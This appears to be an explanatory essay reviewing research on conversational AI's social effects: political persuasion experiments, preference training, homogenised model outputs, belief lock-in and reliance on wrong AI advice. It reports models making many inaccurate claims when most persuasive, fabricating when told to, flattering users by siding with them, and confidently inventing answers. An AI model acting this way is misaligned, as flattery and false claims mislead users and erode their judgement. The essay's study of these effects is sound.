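*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports three such experiments in the UK with 76,977 participants in total. Nineteen models argued for positions on 707 political issues in conversations averaging nine minutes. The average effect was 9.4 points. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted people's views 41% more than a 200-word message from the same model, and between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later. An earlier study, *Testing theories of political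 persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, but it was far smaller.

People hold firmer views about presidential candidates than about most policies, but a short conversation with a chatbot can still shift them. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, *Nature*, December 2025) randomly assigned people to talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in an American, Canadian or Polish election. In the American experiment, which had more than 2,000 participants, about six minutes with a pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a scale of candidate preference (Bailey and Torres, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, 2025). Effects across the three elections were larger than those researchers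 typically find for video advertisements, and Lin and colleagues found that roughly a third of the effect remained after more than a month. Participants knew that the model would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so it is unclear how well the results carry over to a real campaign.

This evidence did not show whether AI could persuade people better than a skilled human could. For a 2026 comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited several kinds of human persuader and paid £1,000 to the best performer in each skilled group. The debaters among them had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also chose the ten policies to be argued. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

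| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in attitudes (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Issues seven days ahead | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 earlier conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
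| AI | Instructions to argue with facts | About 13 |

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. Coaching led them to use more facts, but their results improved too little to distinguish from chance. No individual human reliably outperformed the AI.

The advantage also extended to a small real decision. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children competed with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade participants to donate part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

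Most of the effect then faded. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to an undetectable level. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. No experiment has yet shown whether the effects of dozens of conversations would add up or fade in the same way.

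### Many claims, true or not

The 2025 experiments tested eight styles of argument. Models told to supply facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques that psychologists favour, such as appeals to the listener's moral values, did worse than that basic instruction. Across the conditions, each extra checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

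Training also made models more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues built a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, then used it to choose among at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, which matched a version of GPT-4o. They estimated that using ten times as much computing power in a model's original training would add only about 1.6 points. A group that cannot afford a leading model may therefore be able to build a persuasive one that is not subject to any safeguards the large developers impose.

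In the comparison with human experts, the researchers tested the effect of volume more directly by holding the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under the restriction, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Because length, speed and the number of claims all changed together, the test can't show which mattered most. But participants' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were fell about twice as far as their ratings of how understood they felt, which suggests that information accounted for much of the AI's advantage.

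The information was often wrong. In the 2025 experiments, automated checks that largely agreed with professional fact-checkers rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. Accuracy fell when the models were most persuasive. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a system combining the most persuasive features would shift opinion by 15.9 points, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

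Making more false claims doesn't seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told a model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. David Rand, who worked on both the *Science* and *Nature* papers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." But in the comparison with experts, accurate claims were only about as persuasive as inaccurate ones, and the share of inaccurate claims had almost no relation to whether participants felt that their partner had made things up. A persuader willing to invent claims will never run out of them, as an honest one may. Still, some of the models in that comparison were more accurate than the humans, so an AI can be informative without being careless about facts.

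Changing people's opinions is also different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) studied behaviour such as signing petitions and donating money. Information-dense conversations, which work best for changing attitudes, were less effective at getting people to act. An AI might therefore change people's minds about flood defences without getting them to attend a planning meeting.

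### What personal data adds

Many researchers expected AI to persuade by tailoring arguments to each person. As evidence, people often cite *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In that study, 900 people debated topics such as school uniforms for about ten minutes, against either GPT-4 or another person. Each participant argued a randomly assigned side. In half of the conditions, the opponent knew the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

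In the headline result, where GPT-4 had this information and human opponents did not, people who faced GPT-4 had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than people who faced a human. The claim that GPT-4 won 64.4% of the time comes from converting odds of 1.812 to 1 into a probability. That figure leaves out ties, which some accounts do not mention.

That comparison changes both the opponent and the information, so it can't show what the information added. Measuring that requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the information. The original article reported a statistically significant difference, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, found a calculation error. The corrected estimate is a 48.7% increase in the odds, with a confidence interval from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase, so the benefit could be anywhere from none to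 very large. Human opponents who had the information did no better than those who lacked it. The researchers had also told GPT-4 to write only a sentence or two at each stage, so it could not make the large number of claims that made AI persuasive in the British experiments.

In those experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation added 0.43 points on average across several methods, and never more than 1. But the models had only survey answers and a short explanation of the person's initial view, far less than a chatbot could learn from a year of conversations. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, argues that researchers should ask which kind of tailoring works and by how much, because a persuader can always ignore extra information that doesn't help.

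### Training on approval

In these experiments, researchers told the model which side to argue. An ordinary chatbot usually has no such instruction, and its training may instead lead it to agree with whatever the user already thinks.

Developers commonly refine a chatbot by having people compare its answers. A second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the developer adjusts the chatbot until its answers score highly. Suppose people choose a flattering answer over an equally good but blunter one 55% of the time. The second model learns to score flattery slightly higher, and a chatbot that always gives the top-scoring answer will then flatter every time the two are otherwise equal. Real training has other goals that limit this effect, but a mild preference among users can still become a strong tendency to flatter, which researchers call sycophancy.

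Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured sycophancy in 11 models. On requests for personal advice, the models endorsed the user's actions about 50% more than human advisers did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the writer in every post selected, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. However, this selection means the human verdict never favours the writer, and strangers voting on Reddit may be harsher than a friend would be.

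Two experiments then tested how sycophancy affects people. In the first, 804 participants read a dispute and imagined being the person most readers had blamed. In the second, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model for eight rounds. Half of each group got sycophantic responses, and the rest got more critical ones. In the live conversations, people who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were two to three times as large in the imagined disputes.

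Every participant received either flattering or critical advice, so the experiments can't show how much of the gap came from flattery hardening people's positions and how much from criticism softening them. The experiments also measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised. The sycophantic responses were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. This is a plausible reason for the difference, because people need the other side's view to settle a quarrel.

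Participants also rated the sycophantic model's answers 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. This preference gives developers a commercial reason to keep the flattery, and training on users' ratings can make the next model more sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues did not study political arguments, and a person who wants comfort after a row with a sister may still want a straight answer about pensions. The results therefore lend only indirect support to the fear that private exchanges with AI harden political beliefs.

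### Correcting false beliefs

Chatbots can also move people towards the truth. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* in 2024 that dialogues with AI reduced participants' belief in conspiracy theories, and that the reduction was still present two months later. People worry that chatbots' patience and speed could serve propaganda, but these traits are also useful for teaching. Conspiracy theories are hard to counter with a leaflet or documentary because believers often hold the same belief for different reasons, whereas a chatbot can respond to each believer's own reasons.

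Chatbots may also be a good way to learn about politics. In a 2026 *PNAS Nexus* paper cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, Luettgau and colleagues found that conversational AI increased people's political knowledge as effectively as their own internet searches did.

But language models can also effectively convince people to believe conspiracy theories, according to a 2026 preprint by Costello and colleagues. This would be expected if people give true and false claims about equal weight. If so, whether the dialogues make the public's beliefs more or less accurate depends mainly on what developers and operators tell the models to do, and much less on people's ability to recognize a bad argument.

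### From changed minds to worse decisions

Even large effects on individuals don't show that a public will make worse decisions. Participants in the experiments were paid to talk about politics, and many people would close the chat window if they weren't. In the comparison with experts, a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, which Hackenburg and colleagues accept is hard to reproduce in ordinary life. They also point out that messages vary much more in how many people they reach than in how persuasive they are.

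A persuasive chatbot can have little effect on average opinion if it reaches few voters and its effect fades. Suppose one campaign's chatbot has such a conversation with 10% of voters and its rival's with a different 2%, and that both are equally persuasive. If each conversation has the 12.9-point effect found in the comparison with experts, average opinion moves by about 1 point straight after the conversations. Ten months later, when the effect has fallen to 1.9 points, the shift in the average is about 0.15 points. If the two campaigns reached equal numbers of voters, the average would not move.

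Some problems would remain even if chatbots on both sides had equal reach. If both make false claims, their effects may cancel out on average while leaving voters on each side with more false beliefs. The companies that supply the models would also gain influence, because they decide which positions their models will argue for. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that a small charity could now afford advocacy as skilled as a wealthy lobby's, which may make the contest fairer.

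Whether chatbots narrow or widen disagreement depends heavily on who talks to which model. Take two voters who rate a policy at 30 and 70. If each talks to an advocate for the other side that moves them 10 points, they end at 40 and 60, and the gap between them halves. If both talk to the same advocate in favour, they end at 40 and 80, as far apart as before. If each talks to a model that agrees with them and pushes them 5 points further, they end at 25 and 75, and the gap widens.

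Most of the persuasion research covers the first two arrangements, because the researchers decided what the model would argue. In ordinary life, people choose their own chatbot and how to phrase their questions, and the experiments on sycophancy suggest that they prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. If they also prefer this in politics, conversations with chatbots may reinforce opinions more often than they change them. This is an inference, because no experiment has yet let people use a chatbot of their choice for several months and measured whether their political views moved apart.

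A narrower gap might not mean better judgement, either. In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, Argyle writes that the democratic ideal of yielding to the better argument works only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. The two voters who ended up at 40 and 60 had each heard a case for the other side from a machine, but neither had heard the other's reasons or had to defend their own. AI mediation, in which a model helps people deal with one another directly, is meant to provide that exchange of reasons.

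### Whose opinion is it?

A chatbot can influence a voter without anyone intending it to, for example when the voter asks for a neutral summary of a tax plan and adopts its emphasis. Chris Anderson, a professor at the London School of Economics, and Elena Pro, a doctoral candidate there, consider such influence in the journal *Perspectives on Politics*. According to LSE's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), Anderson thinks the deeper problem is the erosion of "the very capacity to know if a political opinion is your own".

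A chatbot can strengthen one part of citizenship while weakening another. Political scientists have long known that many citizens struggle with political information, rely on mental shortcuts and find it hard to take part. A chatbot can help a tenant understand a rent law and write to her representative, but it may also supply the opinion she sends. Or it may help her work out what she wants, while the systems that rank and filter messages keep her view from reaching anyone. Anderson and Pro argue that the outcome depends on the political task and on how a person uses the tool. For example, she might ask it for the strongest objections to her own view, or she might ask it what to think.

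Their article offers a framework and a research agenda, but it doesn't measure how often AI replaces people's judgement. The idea is also hard to test because people already take political opinions from parents, newspapers, parties and friends, and may be no better at tracing those influences than a chatbot's. But a chatbot's influence may be harder to recognise because it answers the user's own question in a neutral tone, without the party label that would put a reader on guard.

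An experiment could test part of the claim by randomly assigning people different chatbots to use for ordinary political questions, with no instruction to persuade. If people's opinions shifted toward their chatbot's leanings, and they still explained those opinions entirely by their own values and experience, the result would directly support Anderson's worry. If they could identify the influence and set it aside when a friend pointed out an error, a chatbot would look more like an interactive newspaper.

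## Does AI narrow the ideas and futures that people consider?

Voters who consult the same few chatbots may pick up the same mistakes and overlook the same options. The public as a whole could then make worse judgments, even if each voter is better informed than before.

Suppose three engineers estimate how high a river will rise, and the true answer is 300 centimetres. Working alone, they say 260, 315 and 340. They are off by about 32 centimetres on average, but their mistakes partly cancel, as in the wisdom of crowds, so the mean of their estimates, 305, is off by only 5. Now suppose all three start from the same AI system's estimate and adjust it slightly, to 275, 280 and 285. Their average error falls to 20, but all of them are too low, so the mean is off by 20 as well. Both results follow from an exact rule:

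group's squared error = average squared individual error − variance of the estimates

For the engineers working alone, this gives 1,142 − 1,117 = 25. With AI, it gives 417 − 17 = 400. AI help improves a group's judgement only if it reduces the first term by more than it reduces the second.

Variety also helps a group find options, because people who picture a problem differently look for solutions in different places. If ten people each have a 10% chance of thinking of a good flood plan, and they think independently, there is about a 65% chance that at least one of them will. If all ten instead ask a model that has a 30% chance of suggesting the plan and gives everyone the same answer, the group's chance is 30%. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) cites a 2004 finding by Hong and Page that diverse groups of problem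 solvers can outperform groups of more able ones.

Shared models can cause shared errors outside these invented cases too. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes earlier research in which systems built on the same model made correlated errors and decisions.

### How training narrows a model's answers

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of mostly human writing. At this stage, it gives each idea a probability roughly in line with how often people express it. Developers then adjust the model towards answers that people rate highly, a process that can also produce sycophancy. In a common form of this training, the ideal model's probability for each answer is the original probability multiplied by exp(s/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities of all answers add up to 1. Here s is the score that an automated judge gives the answer, and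 a smaller β lets the model move further from its original probabilities.

Suppose the original model compares time to a river in 40% of its metaphors for time. If rivers score 1, everything else scores 0.8, and β is 0.1, the odds of a river metaphor increase by a factor of about 7.4. The model now compares time to a river in 83% of these metaphors, although the judge scored rivers only slightly higher.

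An automated judge's preference may not reflect a difference in quality. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests. Automated judges' scores matched the human ratings less closely when the answers were about equally good. Training on such scores could push a model towards one of several answers that people like equally. Models may also give similar answers because their training data lacks variety or includes text that other models wrote. Jiang and colleagues did not establish which cause matters most.

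### How similar are the answers?

To measure the narrowing, Jiang and colleagues gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, 25 of which they describe in detail, and collected 50 answers per request from each. Software then scored pairs of answers for similarity in meaning, with 1 the highest score. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models to the same request averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair of models, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When asked to describe a phone case, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

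Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that two answers to the same request will always look similar when compared with answers about different subjects. As a fairer baseline, they used pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often. So the models do converge, but much less than the original comparison suggests.

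Schaeffer and colleagues also found that 80.5% of 750 metaphors from 15 newer models compared time to a river. But writers have used this image since Heraclitus, so the models may be copying a human habit. Only a comparison with people could show whether they are. The researchers ran a small pilot with crowdsourced answers, but abandoned it as a baseline because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

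Dong and Yakura come closer to that comparison. They had 644 people write metaphors about experiences such as a boring class, using software that ended the session of anyone who kept switching to another window. They then had three models do the same task as simulated versions of these writers, based on details such as age, first language, education and politics. Every simulated group produced less varied metaphors than every human group. The most varied simulated group, from Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 75% of the variety of people writing without AI. Making the models' word choices more random increased variety only up to a point. One setting increased it further, but about one word in seven was then gibberish. The task was short and differed from the one in the original study, but the result makes it unlikely that the models produce similar writing merely because people do.

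### What happens to people's own ideas

Narrow answers from models don't necessarily narrow users' ideas, because people can reject or rewrite what a model offers. But *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) describes a toy design study by Meincke and colleagues in which 94% of AI-assisted ideas overlapped in concept, compared with none of the ideas people had on their own. Other experiments show smaller losses of variety that depend on what people use AI for.

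Dong and Yakura randomly assigned their writers to work alone, to get five suggested metaphors from GPT-4o, or to write their own metaphor and get suggestions only for the sentence explaining it. The table shows how similar each metaphor was, on average, to the others in its group, so a lower number means more variety.

| Help from AI | Native English speakers | Other writers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.421 | 0.398 |
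| Suggestions for the explanation | 0.426 | 0.409 |
| Suggestions for the metaphor | 0.457 | 0.451 |

Writers' metaphors became less varied when AI suggested them, but not detectably so when AI only helped explain metaphors the writers already had. Help with explanations still made the metaphors and explanations, taken together, more alike, as writers kept their separate ideas but expressed them in a more uniform style. Without AI, non-native speakers produced more varied metaphors than native speakers did, but this difference was no longer detectable once everyone received suggested metaphors.

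Individual writers also had a reason to accept the suggested metaphors. Readers who did not know which writers had used AI rated the AI-assisted work as more apt and better explained, and rated native speakers' AI-assisted metaphors as more novel too. Most of the gain in novelty came from improving the weakest work. As with the shared fishing ground, each writer gains by taking the suggestion, but the group loses variety when everyone does. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) similarly reports that variety keeps falling as more of a population adopts the same AI agent, even though individual pieces improve.

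Rewards can change how people use AI's suggestions. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, ran two trials in which 200 people wrote short stories and 400 wrote a pitch for a camera, half of them with access to OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. The model's full drafts were very similar, and many stories began "I woke up". People edited the drafts heavily and recovered much of the variety. Those who could win a bonus for originality copied less of the AI's text and produced more varied work than those rewarded for technical quality, though the difference was statistically significant only for the pitches. Even so, their work was less varied than that of people writing alone. Participants with more experience of AI relied on it more and wrote more alike, so familiarity may not solve the problem.

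In at least one large experiment, AI increased the variety of people's ideas. *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024) reports that participants thought of new uses for everyday objects after seeing example ideas. When AI ideas were mixed in with the human examples, participants' own ideas were more varied and, on average, neither more nor less creative. This conflicts less with the other results than it seems to, because these participants also saw other people's ideas, whereas Dong and Yakura's writers received a list that came entirely from one model.

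### Can prompts or other models restore variety?

Schaeffer and colleagues tried five other wordings of the request, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, and all five made the answers more varied on most measures. With the most effective wordings, the share of classifiable answers that gave the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from about 3.3 to 4, a change that could be due to chance. Companies could build such instructions into their products, so users would not have to know about them.

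A model can also ask questions instead of making suggestions. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people who refined their ideas by answering a model's questions ended up with more varied ideas than they started with. Suggestions narrowed the ideas in one of the study's experiments but not in another, where people invented products.

Using several models seems less promising, because Jiang and colleagues found that different models give similar answers. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) tested the idea with a game in which players guess a hidden word and learn how close in meaning each guess is. Each player saw the best guess from the previous round as a hint. Groups made up only of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got stuck guessing words close to the hint in 99% of rounds, even when the hint was poor. They scored about 65 on average.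 Mixing Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 raised the average to 73, and mixing Gemini with people raised it to 88, the highest of any kind of group.

The winning groups were not the most varied. Different words made up 58% of guesses in the mixed groups of people and Gemini, compared with 37% in the groups with only Gemini and 86% among people playing alone. People tried distant words, and the model searched thoroughly around the good ones. But the game had a single correct answer, so it was eventually right to narrow the search. A society deciding what kind of health service it wants has no single correct answer to find, so dropping options early could do more harm there.

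### Films, company visions and personal ambitions

Most of these experiments concern metaphors, stories and products, not futures for a whole society. Researchers who study how people picture society's future often examine talk about AI, such as films and executives' essays, rather than the use of AI. Hearing about AI and using it can have different effects, and someone who has never used a chatbot may still have a firm picture of what AI will bring.

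In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 non-STEM undergraduates aged 19 to 23 in Budapest, 30 in 2021 and 2022 and 30 between October 2024 and February 2025. They asked each student to imagine a very bad future and a very good one with AI and robots, 50 to 100 years ahead, regardless of likelihood. They separately asked what the student expected to happen.

Students found it easier to describe bad futures than good ones. They described machine dictatorships and wars against robots, and about a third used a film as shorthand. One answered simply, "Like the Matrix!" Their descriptions of good futures were brief and vague, mentioning better healthcare, better schools and more security. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an imagination gap and attribute it to science fiction, which offers many detailed stories of disaster and few of success. Most students thought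 milder versions of the problems in the films might occur, but did not treat the films as predictions.

The study can't show that films caused the gap, because it had no comparison group that had grown up without them. Disasters may also be easier to describe than a well-run society in any period. The study does suggest that chatbot use was not the original cause, since students also drew on science fiction in the first round of interviews, before ChatGPT was released. The political worry is that people who can picture only futures they want to avoid will find it hard to argue for an alternative. To counter this, Vicsek and Pinter suggest backcasting, in which a group describes a future it wants and works backwards to the steps that could lead there.

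A society may also have a detailed positive vision that leaves out most alternatives. Jasanoff and Kim use the term "sociotechnical imaginaries" for shared pictures of a desirable future that science and technology would make possible. Institutions maintain these pictures and present them to the public, for instance by promising a country that runs on cheap nuclear power. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) applies the idea to two 2024 essays, *The Intelligence Age* by Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic.

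Barkett identifies the same four moves in both essays. Each writer denies being a prophet while making prophecies, presents the arrival of powerful AI as part of history's natural course, admits risks within an optimistic story, and implies that his company is indispensable. Neither writer mentions slower development or leadership by other institutions, even to argue against them, so readers may never consider these options. Both writers' companies answer to no electorate, and the poorer countries they promise to help had no part in writing either essay.

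Barkett's argument is about two texts, and he accepts that his method cannot show how readers responded. The Hungarian interviews give some reason to doubt that the companies' optimism has shaped how the public imagines the future, because students did not find it easy to describe a good future with AI. But the later interviews took place only months after the essays appeared, and an executive's vision may matter more to ministers and investors than to students in Budapest.

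AI could also narrow the futures people imagine for themselves. Fazelpour and Magnani (2025), in *Aspirational Affordances of AI*, start from the idea that people perceive things partly by what they can do with them. Stairs look climbable to many people, but not to someone in a wheelchair. Stories and images can similarly make some lives seem open to a person and others closed. They use the term aspirational harm for cases where AI distorts or reduces this stock of stories and images, so that people cannot imagine possibilities relevant to them. For example, if a chatbot suggested only low-paid jobs to a teenager who had grown up in care, she might never think of becoming a surveyor, even if the suggested jobs all suited her.

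Fazelpour and Magnani give three reasons to worry more about AI than about older media. A chatbot's suggestions are personal and escape public scrutiny. AI is also changing how advertisers, therapists and artists work, so it can affect people who never use it directly. Finally, a few companies control the systems. They stress that the effect depends on the person, and their case studies illustrate the harm but don't show how common it is. If the same teenager had nobody else to ask, even a narrow list could widen her view.

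### Models that learn from their users

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how such narrowing could reinforce itself. People absorb some of a model's views and repeat them in their writing. Developers then train the next version on that writing as though it were independent evidence of what people think. Users make a similar mistake when they take the model's answer as independent support for views it learned from them. Both count the same evidence more than once, and the group may become permanently confident in a false belief.

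In the mathematical version, n users and one model are all trying to estimate the same quantity. The model gives each user's stated confidence a weight a, and each user gives the model's a weight b. One trip around the loop multiplies the recycled confidence by

n × a × b

With 100 users and weights of 0.1, the result is exactly 1. Above 1, confidence grows exponentially while fresh evidence adds only a fixed amount each round, so new evidence never corrects early errors. At 1 or below, the group eventually reaches the truth. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows, so even millions of users may not push the result above 1. The equations leave out fact-checking and any knowledge that models gain independently of people, both of which also work against lock-in.

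Qiu and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation that used ordinary language. They had 100 copies of a small OpenAI model play people with differing opinions on topics such as population decline. Another copy summarised their opinions and presented the summary as expert advice. After 200 rounds, the group had converged near one extreme on all four topics. However, Dong and Yakura's results suggest that simulated people vary less than real ones, so such a simulation may exaggerate how readily the public would converge.

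Usage data provide a more realistic test. Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of more than 800,000 conversations that about 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in what users wrote. This variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of the older GPT-3.5-turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when a new version replaced an old one, as the hypothesis predicts. When they followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures indicated a loss of variety after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

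Qiu and colleagues are not certain why the drops occurred. People may have begun using the new versions for different tasks, and what someone types into a chatbot is an incomplete record of what they believe. The findings do not yet show that a society's beliefs are locking in, but they are a reason to run longer experiments, which AI companies could do by randomly assigning users to different versions.

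### Scenarios and forecasts

The same models could also help people picture more futures. About 22% of the open-ended chatbot requests that Jiang and colleagues classified involved hypothetical scenarios. A student who can describe only a world like the Matrix could get ten detailed good futures from a model in a minute, which would supply the stories that Vicsek and Pinter found missing. Each student would probably gain, but a whole class making the same request might receive much the same ten. The experiments with metaphors suggest that students should first write their own scenarios, in their own language, and then ask the model to develop them. It is still unknown whether this would work as well for a vision of society as it did for a metaphor about a boring class.

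Vicsek and Pinter distinguish what people can envision from what they think is likely. A forecasting system deals with the second, estimating the chance of an outcome that someone has already specified. Suppose a council has three flood plans whose chances of success are 40%, 50% and 60%. If it can't tell them apart and picks one at random, its chance of success is 50%. A perfect forecaster, human or AI, would raise that to 60% by identifying the best plan. Moving the lowest street uphill would have an 80% chance of success, but the forecaster can't help the council choose that plan if nobody has proposed it.

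Cheap forecasts could still widen the search, because the council could test odd proposals that it would once have dismissed as not worth an engineer's time. They would narrow it if officials asked only which future was most likely and planned for that one. Expectations attract money and staff, as Barkett notes, so a forecast can help bring about what it predicts. If a city expects almost everyone to drive, it may build roads instead of railways, and then almost everyone will drive. Councils using the same forecasting system would also share its mistakes, like the three engineers who started from one estimate. A more accurate system would make smaller mistakes, but the councils would have no independent estimates to offset the mistakes that remained.

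## Does reliance on AI erode judgement and shared knowledge?

A council that relies on a flood-forecasting system for twenty years may end up with no engineers who can tell when the system is wrong, because its staff have had little practice at judging floods themselves. They may also have stopped publishing the measurements and reports that other councils and the forecasting system learn from. A society could lose judgement without losing shared knowledge, or the reverse. Public records may keep growing while fewer people can judge what is in them, or people may reason as well as ever but no longer share what they learn.

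### When the advice is wrong

Good judgement includes recognising when one doesn't know enough to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether access to AI affects people's decision to decline to answer, in five experiments with 3,132 participants. If the AI's advice were good, it would be hard to tell over-reliance from efficient delegation, so the researchers wrote questions that their model, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. All six were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Viewers may remember such details, but online text rarely mentions them, so a model trained mostly on that text tends to make up an answer.

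Participants could decline to answer any question. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, while people who could consult the model declined 6%. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so in a repeat the researchers showed participants wrong answers it had given earlier. This time people declined 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with it. When no money was at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of questions correctly and people with AI answered 9.2% correctly, so the AI must have led some people away from correct answers they would otherwise have given. In the one experiment that measured confidence, participants' confidence averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

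In the first two experiments, participants lost nothing for a wrong answer, so they had little reason to decline to answer. In the other three, half the participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows the results of the experiment with 843 participants, where those with money at stake saw a reminder of the terms at every question.

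| | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| AI, no money | 11% | 87% | 2% |
| No AI, money | 27% | 32% | 41% |
| AI, money | 16% | 76% | 8% |

With money at stake, participants consulted the AI on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, down from 5.3, and overrode it more often. But they still declined far less often than people without AI. On these averages, a person without AI would lose about 3 cents over the six questions, and a person with AI about 36 cents. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in search engines, and the results were similar.

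The advice in these experiments was far worse than people get in ordinary use. Under the same payment terms, someone who always followed a model that was right 80% of the time would gain 36 cents, so with a good model it can be rational to stop saying "I don't know". Newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic often answered every question but the hardest correctly when Marcoccia and colleagues tried them. The 9.2% is therefore not an estimate of how accurate AI users generally are. The experiments show that people can follow bad AI advice without noticing that it is bad, but participants had little chance to notice because they answered only six questions, all about obscure details in films.

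Capraro said in IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain* that people usually move only partway towards a human adviser's opinion. But these experiments had no human adviser, so they can't show that people defer more to AI than to a confident friend. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed. The response to money suggests that participants could still use their own judgement but were less willing to.

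### Skills after the AI is gone

To learn whether AI use weakens a skill, researchers have to test people after taking the AI away. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants 12 fraction problems with OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar, which could supply the answers, and then removed it without warning for three more. These participants solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while people who had worked without AI throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%.

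Part of that gap may have come from a flaw in the method. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying the AI's answers. In a second experiment, they screened people with a short test before the AI appeared. The gap in solved problems was then 6 points instead of 17, but still statistically significant. The difference in skipping was not statistically significant.

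How people used the AI seemed to matter. Most AI users in the second experiment said they had mainly asked for answers, and this group solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the 77% among people who had worked alone. People chose how to use the AI, though, so those who asked for hints may have been more motivated. Liu and colleagues suspect that instant answers teach people to expect quick solutions. A simpler explanation is that people who copied the answers had missed practice on 11 problems.

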